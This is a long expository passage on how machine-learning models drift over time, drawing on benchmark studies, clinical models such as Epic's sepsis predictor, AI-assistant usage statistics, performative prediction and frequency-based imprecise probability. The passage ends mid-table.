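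The averages also reflect the amount of training data, not only drift. A model with a cutoff of 1905 counts once in the in-period score but in up to 103 entries of the future score, while a model with a cutoff of 2012 counts once in each. Early models, which were trained on very few portraits, therefore have much more weight in the future score than in the in-period score, and part of the decay would appear even if nothing had changed over time.

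Results for single cutoffs avoid this problem and are less uniform on the portraits. With a cutoff of 1944, average accuracy on later years was lower by 12 points for the feed-forward networks, 16 to 17 for the convolutional and residual networks, 20 for the transformers and 21 for the frozen encoders. With a cutoff of 1978, every model family did better on later years than on 1978 itself, by 1 to 6 points, possibly because the portraits from 1978 were hard to classify.

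### Old models or harder data

Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Tracking Adaptation Time*, separate two possible causes of a drop: the model has not adapted to the new data, or the new data are harder for any model. They compare the old model with one trained on the target period:

g(t, τ) = A(t, τ) / A(τ, τ)

A(t, τ) is the accuracy that a model trained at time t achieves on data from time τ. The ratio is capped at 1. A value of 0.9 means the old model is 90% as accurate as a retrained model would be.

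On yearbook portraits from around 1970, one model's accuracy was about 99% in its own period and 77% on the following years, a drop of 22 points. But 77% was about 90% of the accuracy of retrained models, which implies that they reached only about 86%. By this measure, 13 of the 22 points come from the later portraits being harder to classify and 9 from not retraining the model.

Wild-Time gives a different answer for the same collection. Its model trained on all periods got 94.6% of the portraits after 1970 right, so harder portraits account for only 3.4 of the 18.5 points lost. One likely reason for the disagreement is the choice of comparison model. A single year has only about 400 portraits on average, so a model that relies mainly on that year may do poorly for lack of examples and make the year look harder than it is. Training on all periods avoids this problem but gives the comparison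 model more data than the old model had. The share of a drop attributed to failure to adapt therefore depends on how much data the comparison model gets.

Iovine and colleagues updated a model with each new year of satellite images. Over later years, it kept on average 76% of the accuracy of retrained models. They also measured how many years passed before a model's accuracy changed significantly, following each model for six years and recording a 7 if no significant change had occurred by then. Most methods averaged about six years, which they interpret as a common limit to adaptation. But eight of the updated model's ten values are 7s, so its average mainly reflects the length of the follow-up.

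### Accuracy on a line

Accuracy before a shift often predicts accuracy after it. When Recht and colleagues plotted the old accuracy of each model against its new accuracy, the points lay close to a straight line:

CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7%

ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2%

The ranking of the models hardly changed. Because the slope is above 1, better models lose fewer percentage points of accuracy, but this does not establish that they are more robust, because their error rate can still grow by a larger factor. The best CIFAR-10 model's error rate rose from 1.6% to 4.5%, almost tripling, while a much older method's rose from 14.4% to 26.9%, which is less than double.

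Gardner and colleagues found a similar trend in tabular data. Across 15 tasks and 19 methods, the correlation between accuracy before and after the shift was 0.81. This is weaker evidence about which model to choose, because part of the correlation arises from some tasks being easier than others, both before and after the shift.

In Holzinger and Colletti's figures for the portraits, accuracy within a period predicts accuracy on later years very well, although they write that it does not predict robustness over time. When later accuracy is plotted against in-period accuracy, all 21 models lie within about two points of a line with a slope of roughly 0.78. Because the slope is below 1, the more accurate models lose more points on later years, but they remain more accurate. The network with the highest in-period accuracy, 92.7%, also had the highest accuracy on later years, 79.0%.

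The pattern can fail when P(Y|X) changes. Suppose one model relies on a sign that is right 80% of the time both before and after a shift, while another relies on a sign that is right 95% of the time before and 50% after. The second model is more accurate before the shift but much less accurate after it. Holzinger and Colletti's reviews contain a milder case. Among models trained only on the first half of 2014, the recurrent networks at first had slightly lower error than the feed-forward ones (0.86 against 0.88), but they had higher error on later reviews (1.10 against 0.99).

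A developer who has tested many models on both old and new data can check whether their scores on the two fall along a line. But nobody can tell before any new outcomes arrive whether the next shift will preserve the models' ranking.

### Pretrained models

Large pretrained models, which might be expected to drift less because they have learned from much more varied data, were tested as frozen encoders by Holzinger and Colletti and had the smallest average decay on portraits and reviews. On the portraits, they lie on the same line as the other models, so their smaller decay is about what their lower accuracy would predict. On the reviews, DeBERTa-v3 had the smallest decay of the encoders, 0.043, but its error on later reviews was higher than that of every transformer trained on the task. On the papers, it was one of the two models that lost the most.

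These tests may even overstate how well the pretrained models perform on later text. A text encoder released around 2020 was probably trained on much text from after 2000, so a classifier that uses it has indirect access to later language even if its own training data stops at 2000. Holzinger and Colletti similarly note that the encoder had learned the papers' vocabulary before any of the models encountered it. All their text models use such an encoder in some form, which may explain why most lost only about three points.

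Wild-Time trained the whole pretrained language model on each task, and performance still fell by 9 points on news headlines and 8 on paper titles. Using a larger model, BERT, raised accuracy on later paper titles only from 45.9% to 47.5%.

*LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) uses large language models to convert each row of a table into a numerical representation that reflects what the columns mean. The representation can also include facts about the place where a person lives, which can stand in for variables missing from the table. The paper tests this on 7,650 shifts between places in US census data and finds that these representations help models adapt to a new place. This is evidence that pretrained knowledge can make adaptation easier, which is a separate question from how well an unchanged model performs in a new place.

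The largest encoder that Holzinger and Colletti tested has 184 million parameters, far fewer than today's leading language models. Testing those models would also require data from after their training ended. Otherwise, they could score well on "later" data because their training data already covered that period.

### Falling accuracy and long-run frequencies

A drop in accuracy does not show that relative frequencies have no limit. For example, the relation between a warning sign and loan default could reverse every ten years while half of all borrowers default every year. A model trained on one decade would then always fail in the next, but the relative frequency of default would still have a limit of one half.

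Conversely, a split by time can show no drop in accuracy even when the frequency of the outcome never settles. Suppose defaults follow the doubling blocks from earlier, and the interest rate shows whether the current probability of default is 0.2 or 0.8. A model that has learned both cases predicts "no default" in the 0.2 blocks and "default" in the 0.8 blocks, so it is right 80% of the time in every block.

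## Models and data streams in use

A test split by time uses records that already exist. Once a model is in use, people also change the products, records and habits around it, sometimes because of the model. An early example is Google Flu Trends, which Google launched in 2008 to estimate from searches how many Americans were seeing a doctor with flu-like symptoms. Its designers compared about 50 million search terms with past figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, and kept the 45 that worked best.

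Google Flu Trends missed the first wave of the 2009 swine flu pandemic, and Google revised it. In *The Parable of Google Flu* (2014), Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues report that the revised version's estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. A simple forecast from the CDC's slightly older figures had an average error about a third smaller than the service's. Combining the two sources cut the error to less than half that of Google Flu Trends alone, so the search data still added useful information.

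Lazer and colleagues suggest two main causes. The first is a flaw in the original model, not a distribution shift. With so many candidate terms and so few weeks of flu data, some terms probably matched by chance or only because they were also popular in winter. The second is that Google had changed its search engine, for instance by suggesting related searches, which may have led more healthy people to search for flu. Outsiders couldn't measure how much each cause contributed because Google had not published the terms. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

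### Surgical risk models over ten years

Hospitals use risk models to tell patients how likely a complication is, so the models' probabilities need to be well calibrated. For example, about 10% of the patients given a 10% risk should have the complication. In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) used 1,739,666 operations at US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals to study how calibration changes over time. They trained three models on operations from 2013 and tested them every quarter from 2014 to 2023. They also tested versions that a monitoring system recalibrated whenever calibration got worse. Recalibrating a model adjusts its probabilities without retraining it.

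| Outcome within 30 days | Rate in 2013 | Recalibrations, 2014–2023 | Result of recalibrating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.1% | 2 | Calibration stable, accuracy not restored |
| Unplanned readmission | 9.3% | 6 | Calibration and accuracy both restored |
| Pneumonia | 2.3% | 4 | Calibration stable, accuracy not restored |

Without recalibration, calibration and accuracy got worse for all three models, most of all for readmission. The readmission rate fell to 7.3% by 2023, so a model that kept predicting an average of 9.3% would have overstated the risk by more than a quarter. Such a model also puts too many patients above a fixed alarm threshold, so it catches more of the true cases but raises more false alarms. This fits the old model's rise in sensitivity and fall in accuracy.

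A change in the mix of patients does not easily explain the fall in readmissions. In the later years, a larger share of patients had a recorded diagnosis of heart failure (12.3%, against 9.9% in 2013) or kidney failure (14.6%, against 11.5%), which should have raised the rate. So patients with the same records were probably less likely to return than before, which is a conditional shift. Care may have improved, or hospitals may have begun to record milder cases of these diagnoses, and the published figures don't separate the two.

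The drift also differed between groups. Calibration of the original pneumonia model worsened for men but stayed stable for women. Its accuracy fell more for Black patients than for White patients, and recalibrating helped both groups but didn't close the gap. Because 91% of the patients were men, a hospital that monitored only the overall figures would mostly have tracked the model's performance for men.

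A simple correction is sometimes enough to adapt a model to distribution shift. *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality* examined intensive care patients in the Polish region of Silesia from 2010 to 2020. After adjustment for other factors, 15 of 37 factors had a significantly different association with death in different periods. A model tested on later patients still ranked them by risk as well as it had ranked earlier ones, partly because the changes offset each other. It overstated the overall risk of death, but re-estimating a single number, the baseline risk, can correct this.

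Frequent retraining may not be worth its cost in such cases. Rahman and Tabassum used 1.35 million loans from 2007 to 2018 to simulate yearly decisions about updating a credit model. Updating selectively cut retraining-related costs by about 73% compared with retraining every year, but made the model modestly worse at ranking borrowers. The saving depends partly on their assumption that retraining costs five times as much as recalibrating.

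In these studies, nobody used the surgical models or the credit model to make decisions, so the models could not have caused the drift. This makes the drift easier to interpret.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment can save lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, whose software manages patient records at many US hospitals, released a model that calculates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. According to Healthcare Innovation, Epic developed it using data from more than 400,000 patient encounters from 2013 to 2015. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

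*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested the Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. The model's AUC was 0.63, where 0.5 is chance, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. It raised alerts for 18% of all patients but missed 67% of those with sepsis. According to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic replied that a higher alert threshold would suit doctors and nurses because it reduces false alarms. A higher threshold would also make the model miss more cases, and it would not change the AUC, which does not depend on the threshold.

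Much of this gap came from differences in how sepsis was defined and which scores were counted, rather than from distribution shift. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic had identified sepsis from hospital bills and dated its onset to when clinicians intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used a clinical definition and excluded scores that came after clinicians had already acted. The original model also used antibiotic orders as an input, so it could get credit for "predicting" sepsis that a doctor had already recognized. The model might have scored about as poorly on the Michigan test in 2015.

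The start of the COVID-19 pandemic provides clearer evidence of a shift. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the weeks before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. Three weeks before, the model raised alerts for 953 of 10,159 patients a day, or 9%. Three weeks after, it raised them for 1,363 of 6,634, or 21%. The University of Michigan switched the alerts off in April 2020 after nurses complained that there were too many.

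Hospitals had canceled planned operations, which removed many healthier patients. But even if none of the missing patients would have triggered an alert, their absence could have raised the share only to 953 of 6,634, or 14%. The rest of the rise must come from more patients having alerts. Many of these patients may have been seriously ill, and Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, so the extra alerts aren't evidence that the model got worse at recognizing sepsis.

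In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which each hospital can adjust to its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters between 2023 and 2025.

| Health system | Encounters with sepsis | AUC | Alert threshold that catches 60% of cases | Patients with an alert who had sepsis |
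|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 5.9% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 7.1% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.7% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 2.2% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The new version did better than the old one at all four. But even after local adjustment, a score of 30 was well above the threshold in Michigan and below it at Emory. The model did best where more patients already had sepsis on arrival, which is easier to predict than sepsis that develops during the stay. Results also depend on how researchers count. At Emory, the AUC was 0.90 when each stay counted once but 0.76 when every score during the stay counted separately.

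*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) also found large differences between hospitals. The average AUC across its three studies of the first version was 0.65. The heterogeneity index of 99.7% means that the variance of the results was about 330 times what chance would explain. Lexis's Q, the square root of that ratio, was about 18.

The first version, by contrast, shows little sign of having got worse with age. It still ran in the background during the 2026 study, where its AUC was between 0.65 and 0.84, compared with 0.63 in 2018–2019. However, the two studies defined sepsis differently, and only one of the four health systems took part in both.

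### Chest X-rays during COVID-19

In one medical imaging study, the data clearly changed but the model's measured performance did not. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) used 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at a hospital system in Mississauga, Canada. A model checked each image for 14 kinds of findings. From March 2020, many X-rays had a pattern typical of COVID-19 that had been uncommon before, and fewer patients came in with other diseases.

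The model's average AUC hardly changed, but a detector that compared the images and the model's outputs with those of earlier months found the shift after some delay. A likely reason the AUC stayed stable is that the model detected findings rather than their causes. Cloudy areas in the lungs look similar whether a virus or a bacterium causes them, so the model could still detect them. AUC also doesn't measure calibration, and an average over 14 findings can hide a drop in one of them.

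The labels are another weak point. A language program extracted them from the radiologists' reports, and a new disease could change how radiologists write. If the labels and the model went wrong in the same way, performance would look stable when it wasn't.

Kore and colleagues also artificially changed the mix of patients. With 4,000 images in each sample, their combined detector detected an extra 5% of images from patients aged 18 to 35, but for patients over 65 it detected the change only at an extra 30%. With 500 images in each sample, it did not detect even large increases in the share of men. A small hospital may need months to collect 4,000 chest X-rays, and a change could affect many patients in that time.

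A change in the mix of patients can raise a model's overall error rate even if its error rate for each group stays the same. Suppose a model is wrong for 5% of men and 20% of women, and a hospital checks it every month on 90 men and 10 women because that was once its mix of patients. The check gives an error rate of 6.5%. If nine in ten patients are now women, the real error rate is 18.5%, but the check still gives 6.5%.

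### Which cases become known

These cases can't show how often models fail in use. By August 2025, 95 health care organizations with 731 hospitals were using the second Epic model, but the 2026 validation covers only four health systems. More than 100 organizations were still using the first version. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (2026) refers to only a few recent reports on how hospitals monitor medical AI in use.

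Published failures are unlikely to be typical. A study of a widely used product that performs badly is publishable, but a hospital that switches off a local model has little reason to write about it. Researchers who study drift also look for periods when something changed. Wild-Time, for example, includes only datasets with a substantial drop in performance. The pandemic was an unusually large shock, so it is a poor guide to an ordinary year.

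Some models have performed well over several years of use. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant et al., 2025) evaluated a Google system that screens for eye damage due to diabetes, using a random sample of about 1% of the patients screened at 45 sites between January 2019 and July 2023. The system caught 97% of severe cases and correctly cleared 96% of the other patients. Because the sample was random, this is better evidence than a collection of known failures. But the result is an average over four and a half years, so it could hide a gradual decline, and Google has an interest in publishing good results. Models that fail early also tend to drop out of use, which makes those still in use look more stable than models in general.

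### What people ask AI assistants to do

Requests to AI assistants are less subject to this kind of selection, because companies record them whether or not anything goes wrong. Analysts can also track their relative frequencies directly, rather than through a model's accuracy. OpenAI's study *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji and colleagues, 2025) classified about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025. A report in the Anthropic Economic Index, Anthropic's series on the use of its assistant Claude, compares one million conversations from February 2026 with a sample from the previous November (Anthropic, 2026).

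| Share of use | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT: not related to work | 53% (June 2024) | 73% (June 2025) |
| ChatGPT: writing | 36% (July 2024) | 24% (July 2025) |
| ChatGPT: looking for information | 14% (July 2024) | 24% (July 2025) |
| ChatGPT: technical help | 12% (July 2024) | 5% (July 2025) |
| Claude: personal use | 35% (November 2025) | 42% (February 2026) |
| Claude: coursework | 19% (November 2025) | 12% (February 2026) |
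| Claude: ten most common work tasks | 24% (November 2025) | 19% (February 2026) |

With samples this large, chance explains almost none of these changes, but they do not all mean that people changed their habits.

Some of the change occurred because students in several countries were on vacation during the February sample. If their absence explained the entire drop in coursework, the other shares would have grown in proportion without anyone else changing what they did. Personal use would have risen from 35% to 38%, and work from 46% to 50%. But work stayed at 46%, and the other 4 points of the rise in personal use need a different explanation.

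Anthropic points to sign-ups by more casual users. The newest users devoted 44% of their conversations to personal matters, compared with 38% for people who had joined a year earlier. Because this difference is only 6 points, new users could explain a 4-point rise only if the typical user had become much newer within three months. For ChatGPT, Chatterji and colleagues followed groups of users who had joined at the same time and found that the shift away from work came mainly from changes within these groups, not from the arrival of different people. This is the best evidence in either study that users changed their behavior.

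Product changes also affect the statistics. Programmers have been moving from the Claude chat website to Claude Code, a tool that works on code directly and splits a job into many small requests. The same work is then counted in different statistics and as more requests. Chatterji and colleagues similarly suggest that technical help fell in ChatGPT because programmers began to use OpenAI's models through other software.

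Finally, the categories can change. Anthropic put coding at 36% of use for August 2025, and computer and mathematical tasks at 35% for February 2026. But its March 2026 report describes an 18% fall in computer and mathematical tasks on the Claude website since August. A share of 35% after that fall implies an August share of about 43%. New categories may explain part of the mismatch. Business Data Solutions' *Anthropic Economic Index report 5* (2026) notes that the March report uses occupation codes from 2019, while earlier ones used codes from 2010. Chatterji and colleagues avoid this problem by applying the same classification to the whole period.

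The day a sample is taken can affect it as much as several months of change. In the June 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) found that personal use rose from about 35% on weekdays to just under 50% on weekends. On the day before the US tax deadline in April, questions about taxes were eight times as common as on an average day in May. These cycles average out over a long record.

Growth can keep a relative frequency from settling for a while. ChatGPT's consumer users sent about 450 million messages a day in June 2024 and 2.6 billion a day in June 2025. If growth continues at that rate, each year contains more messages than all earlier years combined, as with the doubling blocks, so changes don't average out. Such growth can't continue forever, because the number of people is limited, but it can last for as long as anyone has data.

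### Models that change their own data

An alert from the Epic model may lead a doctor to order a blood culture and antibiotics. Researchers often identify sepsis partly from such orders, so alerts can create some of the cases they appear to predict. Wong and colleagues say this may inflate the model's measured accuracy, although the number of sepsis cases did not change noticeably when the second version replaced the first. Alerts can also lower measured accuracy, because a correct warning looks like a false alarm if it leads to treatment that prevents sepsis.

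In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues give a general theory of such effects. Let θ stand for a model's parameters. The theory replaces the single data-generating distribution with a map D, which assigns to each θ the distribution D(θ) of the data that arise when people use that model. The expected loss of the model in use is its performative risk:

PR(θ) = expected loss of θ on data from D(θ)

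A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk. It is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data that result from deploying it. A developer who keeps retraining on the latest data will stop changing the model once it is stable, but a stable model may not be optimal.

Suppose a ward's model gives every patient the same risk θ of a complication, and staff take more precautions when θ is higher. If staff respond mildly, the complication rate is 30% − 0.5θ. If they respond strongly, it is 50% − 1.5θ, or zero if that would be negative. The loss is the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a complication and 0 otherwise. The prediction that minimizes this loss for a fixed set of patients is their complication rate, so at each retraining the ward sets θ to the latest rate.

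| Model | Prediction with a mild response | Prediction with a strong response |
|---|---|---|
| First | 24% | 24% |
| Second | 18% | 14% |
| Third | 21% | 29% |
| Fourth | 19.5% | 6.5% |
| Fifth | 20.25% | 40.25% |
| Sixth | 19.875% | 0% |
| Seventh | 20.06% | 50% |

In both cases a prediction of 20% is stable, because it leads to a rate of 20%. With the mild response, each retraining halves the distance to 20%, and the predictions converge. With the strong response, the distance grows by half each time until the predictions alternate between 0% and 50%. Each model then matches the rate in its training data exactly, but its prediction is off by 50 percentage points for the patients it is used on.

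Perdomo and colleagues prove a general version of this condition. Let ε measure how far the distribution can move when the parameters change by one unit. Retraining converges to a single stable point if

ε < γ / β

where γ is a lower bound on how strongly the loss curves as the parameters change, and β limits how quickly its slope changes with the parameters or the data. In the example γ/β is 1, and ε is 0.5 for the mild response and 1.5 for the strong one. They also show that stable and optimal models lie close together when ε is small, under similar conditions on the loss.

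The optimal prediction with the mild response is 27.5%, not 20%. It overstates the risk, since it leads to a complication rate of only 16.25%. But its expected loss is 0.149 instead of 0.16, because rarer complications are easier to predict. Minimizing expected loss can also favor harmful predictions. If staff gave up on patients with a high predicted risk, so that the rate was 30% + 0.7θ, the optimal prediction would be 100%. Every patient would then have the complication, and the model would never be wrong. Low error on data that a model helps to produce is therefore not enough to show that the model is useful.

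The theory assumes that D stays fixed, so that the data change only when the model does. In a real hospital, staff, patients and treatments also change, so an analyst who sees the complication rate change after an update cannot simply attribute this to the model. A trial that gives the predictions to randomly chosen wards and not to others could separate the model's effect from the effects of these other changes.

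Feedback can also keep a relative frequency from settling even if people's response never changes. Suppose the ward with the strong response doubles the wait before each new retraining. Its complication rate then alternates between 0% and 50% over longer and longer periods, and the cumulative share of patients with complications keeps swinging between about 17% and 33%.

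## Probability when frequencies have no limit

If probability means long-run relative frequency, a complication has no probability on a ward where the share of patients who have one never settles. Several researchers have worked on a broader theory that describes such an event by the range of values to which its frequency keeps returning. The theory builds on a definition Richard von Mises proposed in 1919.

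### Von Mises's collectives

Modern textbooks usually start with a probability distribution and treat data as draws from it. Von Mises started with the data, in the form of an endless sequence of outcomes ω₁, ω₂, …. He called the sequence a collective if it met two conditions. The first is that every event A of interest has a limiting relative frequency, which he defined as its probability:

P(A) = lim (1/n) · Σ 1_A(ωᵢ)

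Here 1_A(ωᵢ) is 1 if A occurs at step i and 0 otherwise, and the sum runs over the first n steps.

Von Mises's second condition is that the limit must stay the same in every subsequence picked out by a selection rule. A selection rule decides at each step whether to include the next outcome, using only earlier outcomes and the position in the sequence. For example, a rule might include a toss only after three tails in a row. If a rule picked out a subsequence with a higher proportion of heads, a gambler could use it to make a steady profit, so von Mises called this condition the "law of the excluded gambling system". The odd and even days with probabilities 0.2 and 0.8 meet the first condition but fail the second, because selecting only odd days changes the limit from 0.5 to 0.2.

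No nontrivial sequence can satisfy the second condition for every rule. If any list of positions counts as a rule, then one rule selects exactly the tosses that land heads, and the frequency of heads among them is 1. Von Mises therefore required the condition only for a set of rules chosen for the problem at hand, so whether a sequence counts as random depends on that set.

His definition gives probabilities only to events in a long series, and he considered the probability of a single event, such as one patient's death, meaningless. Limiting frequencies also break countable additivity, the standard rule that the probability of any one of an infinite sequence of mutually exclusive events happening is the sum of their probabilities. If a hospital numbers its patients 1, 2, 3 and so on forever, each number appears only once and has a limiting frequency of 0. These frequencies sum to 0, but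 every patient has a number, so the frequency of having some number is 1.

### Why the strong law cannot supply the limit

The strong law of large numbers guarantees that relative frequencies converge with probability one under an assumed probability measure P, which does not prove that the limit exists. To apply the law to rain in a real city, people have to assume that an event with probability zero under P will not happen, and whether this assumption is justified depends on what P means.

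If P is itself a limiting frequency, the law is about an endless series of cities, each with an endless record of rain, and it means that the share of cities where the frequency of rain converges approaches 1. But this assumes that this share has a limit, which needs its own justification, and so on without end. If P instead expresses a degree of belief, the law describes what someone with certain beliefs should expect from the rain, not what the rain will do. Fröhlich and colleagues consider any attempt to justify stable frequencies this way doomed.

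Topology provides a way to judge which sequences are rare without choosing a probability measure P. Suppose two players take turns extending a sequence of zeros and ones by any finite number of terms. On each turn, one player can add enough ones to push the frequency of ones close to 1, then enough zeros to push it close to 0. The other player can't stop this, so the frequency never settles to a limit. Sequences whose frequencies have a limit are therefore rare by the standard topological measure of size, which corresponds to this game.

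This means that any argument that the frequency of sixes is stable needs evidence about dice, such as comparisons like those Lexis made for births. It doesn't give a gambler reason to expect the frequency to become unstable.

### A sequence that never settles

The simplest example alternates blocks of ones and zeros, each twice as long as the one before: 1, 00, 1111, 00000000 and so on.

| Last block | Observations so far | Ones so far | Relative frequency of ones |
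|---|---|---|---|
| 1 one | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 zeros | 3 | 1 | 0.333 |
| 4 ones | 7 | 5 | 0.714 |
| 8 zeros | 15 | 5 | 0.333 |
| 16 ones | 31 | 21 | 0.677 |
| 32 zeros | 63 | 21 | 0.333 |
| 64 ones | 127 | 85 | 0.669 |
| 128 zeros | 255 | 85 | 0.333 |

The frequency is exactly 1/3 after every block of zeros, and it approaches 2/3 at the ends of the blocks of ones. In between, it moves in smaller and smaller steps, so it comes arbitrarily close to every value from 1/3 to 2/3 infinitely often. Each of these values is a cluster point of the sequence of frequencies.

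The faster the blocks grow, the larger the swings. If each block is c times as long as the previous one, the frequency eventually swings between 1/(1 + c) and c/(1 + c). With c = 10, it swings between 9% and 91%, and with c = 1.1, only between 47.6% and 52.4%. If the blocks have lengths 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, the frequency settles at 50%, because each new block makes up a shrinking share of the record.

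### From cluster points to upper and lower probabilities

Every bounded sequence of numbers has at least one cluster point. Victor Ivanenko and his collaborators used this fact to describe sequences without limits. They expected to find such sequences wherever people act deliberately. Fröhlich and colleagues simplified their construction and connected it to the theory of imprecise probability, which Peter Walley had developed mainly as a theory of belief.

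With more than two possible outcomes, the relative frequencies after n observations form a list of numbers that add up to 1, so they are themselves a probability distribution. The set 𝒫 of all cluster points of these distributions is what Ivanenko called the statistical regularity of the sequence. In the language of imprecise probability, it is a credal set, a set of distributions used in place of a single one. The highest and lowest probabilities that it gives to an event are the event's upper and lower probability:

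upper P(A) = lim sup rₙ(A) and lower P(A) = lim inf rₙ(A)

The limit superior (lim sup) of a relative frequency is its largest cluster point, and the limit inferior (lim inf) is its smallest. In the doubling-blocks sequence, the frequency of ones has a lim sup of 2/3 and a lim inf of 1/3. If the frequency converges, the two are equal, and their shared value is von Mises's probability.

The same idea works for averages. Let X be a loss that depends on the outcome. Its upper prevision is

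R(X) = lim sup (1/n) · Σ X(ωᵢ) = sup { E_P[X] : P in 𝒫 }

The right-hand side is the highest expected loss under any distribution in the credal set. Suppose an insurer pays 90 kroner for every 1 and 30 kroner for every 0. Its average payment is 30 + 60·rₙ, which oscillates between 50 and 70 kroner, so R(X) is 70.

This number is also the smallest fixed premium per observation for which the insurer's average loss, after subtracting the premium, has a limit superior of at most zero. With a premium of 60 kroner, the insurer would be behind by an average of nearly 10 kroner per observation again and again, however long the record becomes. The criterion applies only to the average loss, so the total loss can still grow. A total loss of √n kroner after n observations would meet the criterion, although the insurer would be 1,000 kroner behind after a million observations.

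Walley calls an upper prevision coherent if it has three properties:

- It is never higher than the largest possible loss.
- Multiplying every loss by the same positive number multiplies the upper prevision by that number.
- The upper prevision of two combined losses is at most the sum of their separate upper previsions.

The last property can hold with a strict inequality because the running averages of two losses may peak at different times. In the doubling-blocks sequence, a loss of 1 whenever a one appears has an upper prevision of 2/3, and so does a loss of 1 whenever a zero appears. The two losses always add up to 1, so the upper prevision of their sum is 1, which is less than the 4/3 obtained by adding their upper previsions.

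A list of upper and lower probabilities can contain less information than the credal set. Suppose a lender's cumulative record moves back and forth along a straight line between two mixes of borrowers:

| Borrower | Cost to lender (kroner) | First mix | Second mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays on time | 0 | 30% | 40% |
| Pays late | 1,000 | 50% | 20% |
| Defaults | 2,000 | 20% | 40% |

The average cost is 900 kroner for the first mix and 1,000 for the second, so the upper prevision is 1,000. Someone who knew only the range for each type of borrower would also have to allow for a mix of 30% on time, 30% late and 40% in default. That mix costs 1,100 kroner on average but never occurs in the cumulative record.

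### The generalized Bayes rule

To define the conditional probability of A given B, von Mises counted how often A occurs among the observations in which B occurs. This still works without limits, because the conditional frequencies also have cluster points. Fröhlich and colleagues prove that if the lower probability of B is above zero, the result is the same as conditioning every distribution in the credal set separately:

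R(X | B) = sup { E_P[X | B] : P in 𝒫 }

This is the generalized Bayes rule, the main rule for updating imprecise probabilities. Equivalently, R(X | B) is the number α that solves R(1_B · (X − α)) = 0. It is the fair fixed price for taking on the loss X in a deal that applies only when B occurs.

Suppose a railway's cumulative record swings between two states. In one, 40% of days are rainy and 10% are both rainy and delayed, so delays affect 25% of rainy days. In the other, 20% of days are rainy and 8% are both, so delays affect 40% of rainy days. The conditional probability of a delay given rain therefore ranges from 25% to 40%. The upper value of 40% can't be found by dividing the upper probability of "rainy and delayed" by the upper probability of rain, which gives 25%, or by the lower probability of rain, which gives 50%.

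Conditioning can make a precise probability imprecise. Suppose a warning light comes on at random on half of all days. A machine alternates between failing exactly when the light is on and failing exactly when it is off, switching after blocks of days that double in length. The machine fails on half of all days in the long run, so the probability of failure is exactly 0.5. But the frequency of failure among days when the light is on keeps swinging between 1/3 and 2/3, as does the frequency among days when it is off. Once the operator sees whether the light is on, the probability of failure therefore changes from 0.5 to a range. The frequencies of inputs and outcomes can thus both be stable while the relation between them keeps changing.

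Independence also need not be symmetric. Fröhlich and colleagues call B irrelevant to A if conditioning on B leaves the upper probability of A unchanged. Unlike in standard probability theory, A may still be relevant to B. Conditional probability is also defined for events that occur only a few times. Fröhlich and colleagues regard this as an advantage over the standard theory, which leaves the conditional probability undefined when B has probability zero. But it also means that a single observation can produce a probability of 1. If A and B each occur once, and at the same time, the probability of A given B is 1.

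### From a set back to a sequence

For events with two outcomes, a sequence with any desired range of frequencies is easy to construct. For a range from 0.1 to 0.7, the sequence adds ones until their frequency reaches 0.7, then zeros until it falls to 0.1, and repeats. The rise from 0.1 to 0.7 triples the length of the sequence and the fall multiplies it by seven, so each full swing makes the sequence 21 times as long.

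With more possible outcomes, the frequencies move through a space of distributions, and a suitably chosen sequence of outcomes can make them follow almost any path in that space. Fröhlich and colleagues show how to make them trace a closed curve repeatedly. Using a curve that follows the boundary of a convex set of distributions, they prove that for finitely many outcomes, every coherent upper prevision is the upper prevision of some sequence, which is a converse to the earlier result.

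They conclude that imprecise probabilities have a frequency interpretation, even when someone uses them to express beliefs. A person who thinks the chance of rain is between 20% and 30% can be understood as reasoning about a sequence whose frequency keeps moving within that range. The theorem shows that such a sequence exists mathematically, but it is no evidence that the weather produces one.

In 1991, Adrian Papamarcou and Terrence Fine had proved a related theorem that preserves more of von Mises's idea of randomness. They showed that for any set of distributions and any countable list of selection rules, some sequence has the set's upper probabilities both overall and in every subsequence the rules select. None of the rules therefore selects a more stable part of the record. However, their result covers only upper probabilities of events, which contain less information than upper previsions.

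### When each outcome has its own probability

Fröhlich and Williamson use a model closer to ordinary statistics, in which the outcomes are independent and each has its own distribution, mᵢ, from a set M. They distinguish two ways such data can differ from i.i.d. data. The overall frequencies may have no limit, or some subsequences may have frequencies that differ from the overall ones.

An example from Cozman and Chrisman shows how the two can differ. It uses two coins, one that lands heads with probability 1/3 and the other with probability 2/3.

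| Order in which the coins are used | Long-run frequency of heads |
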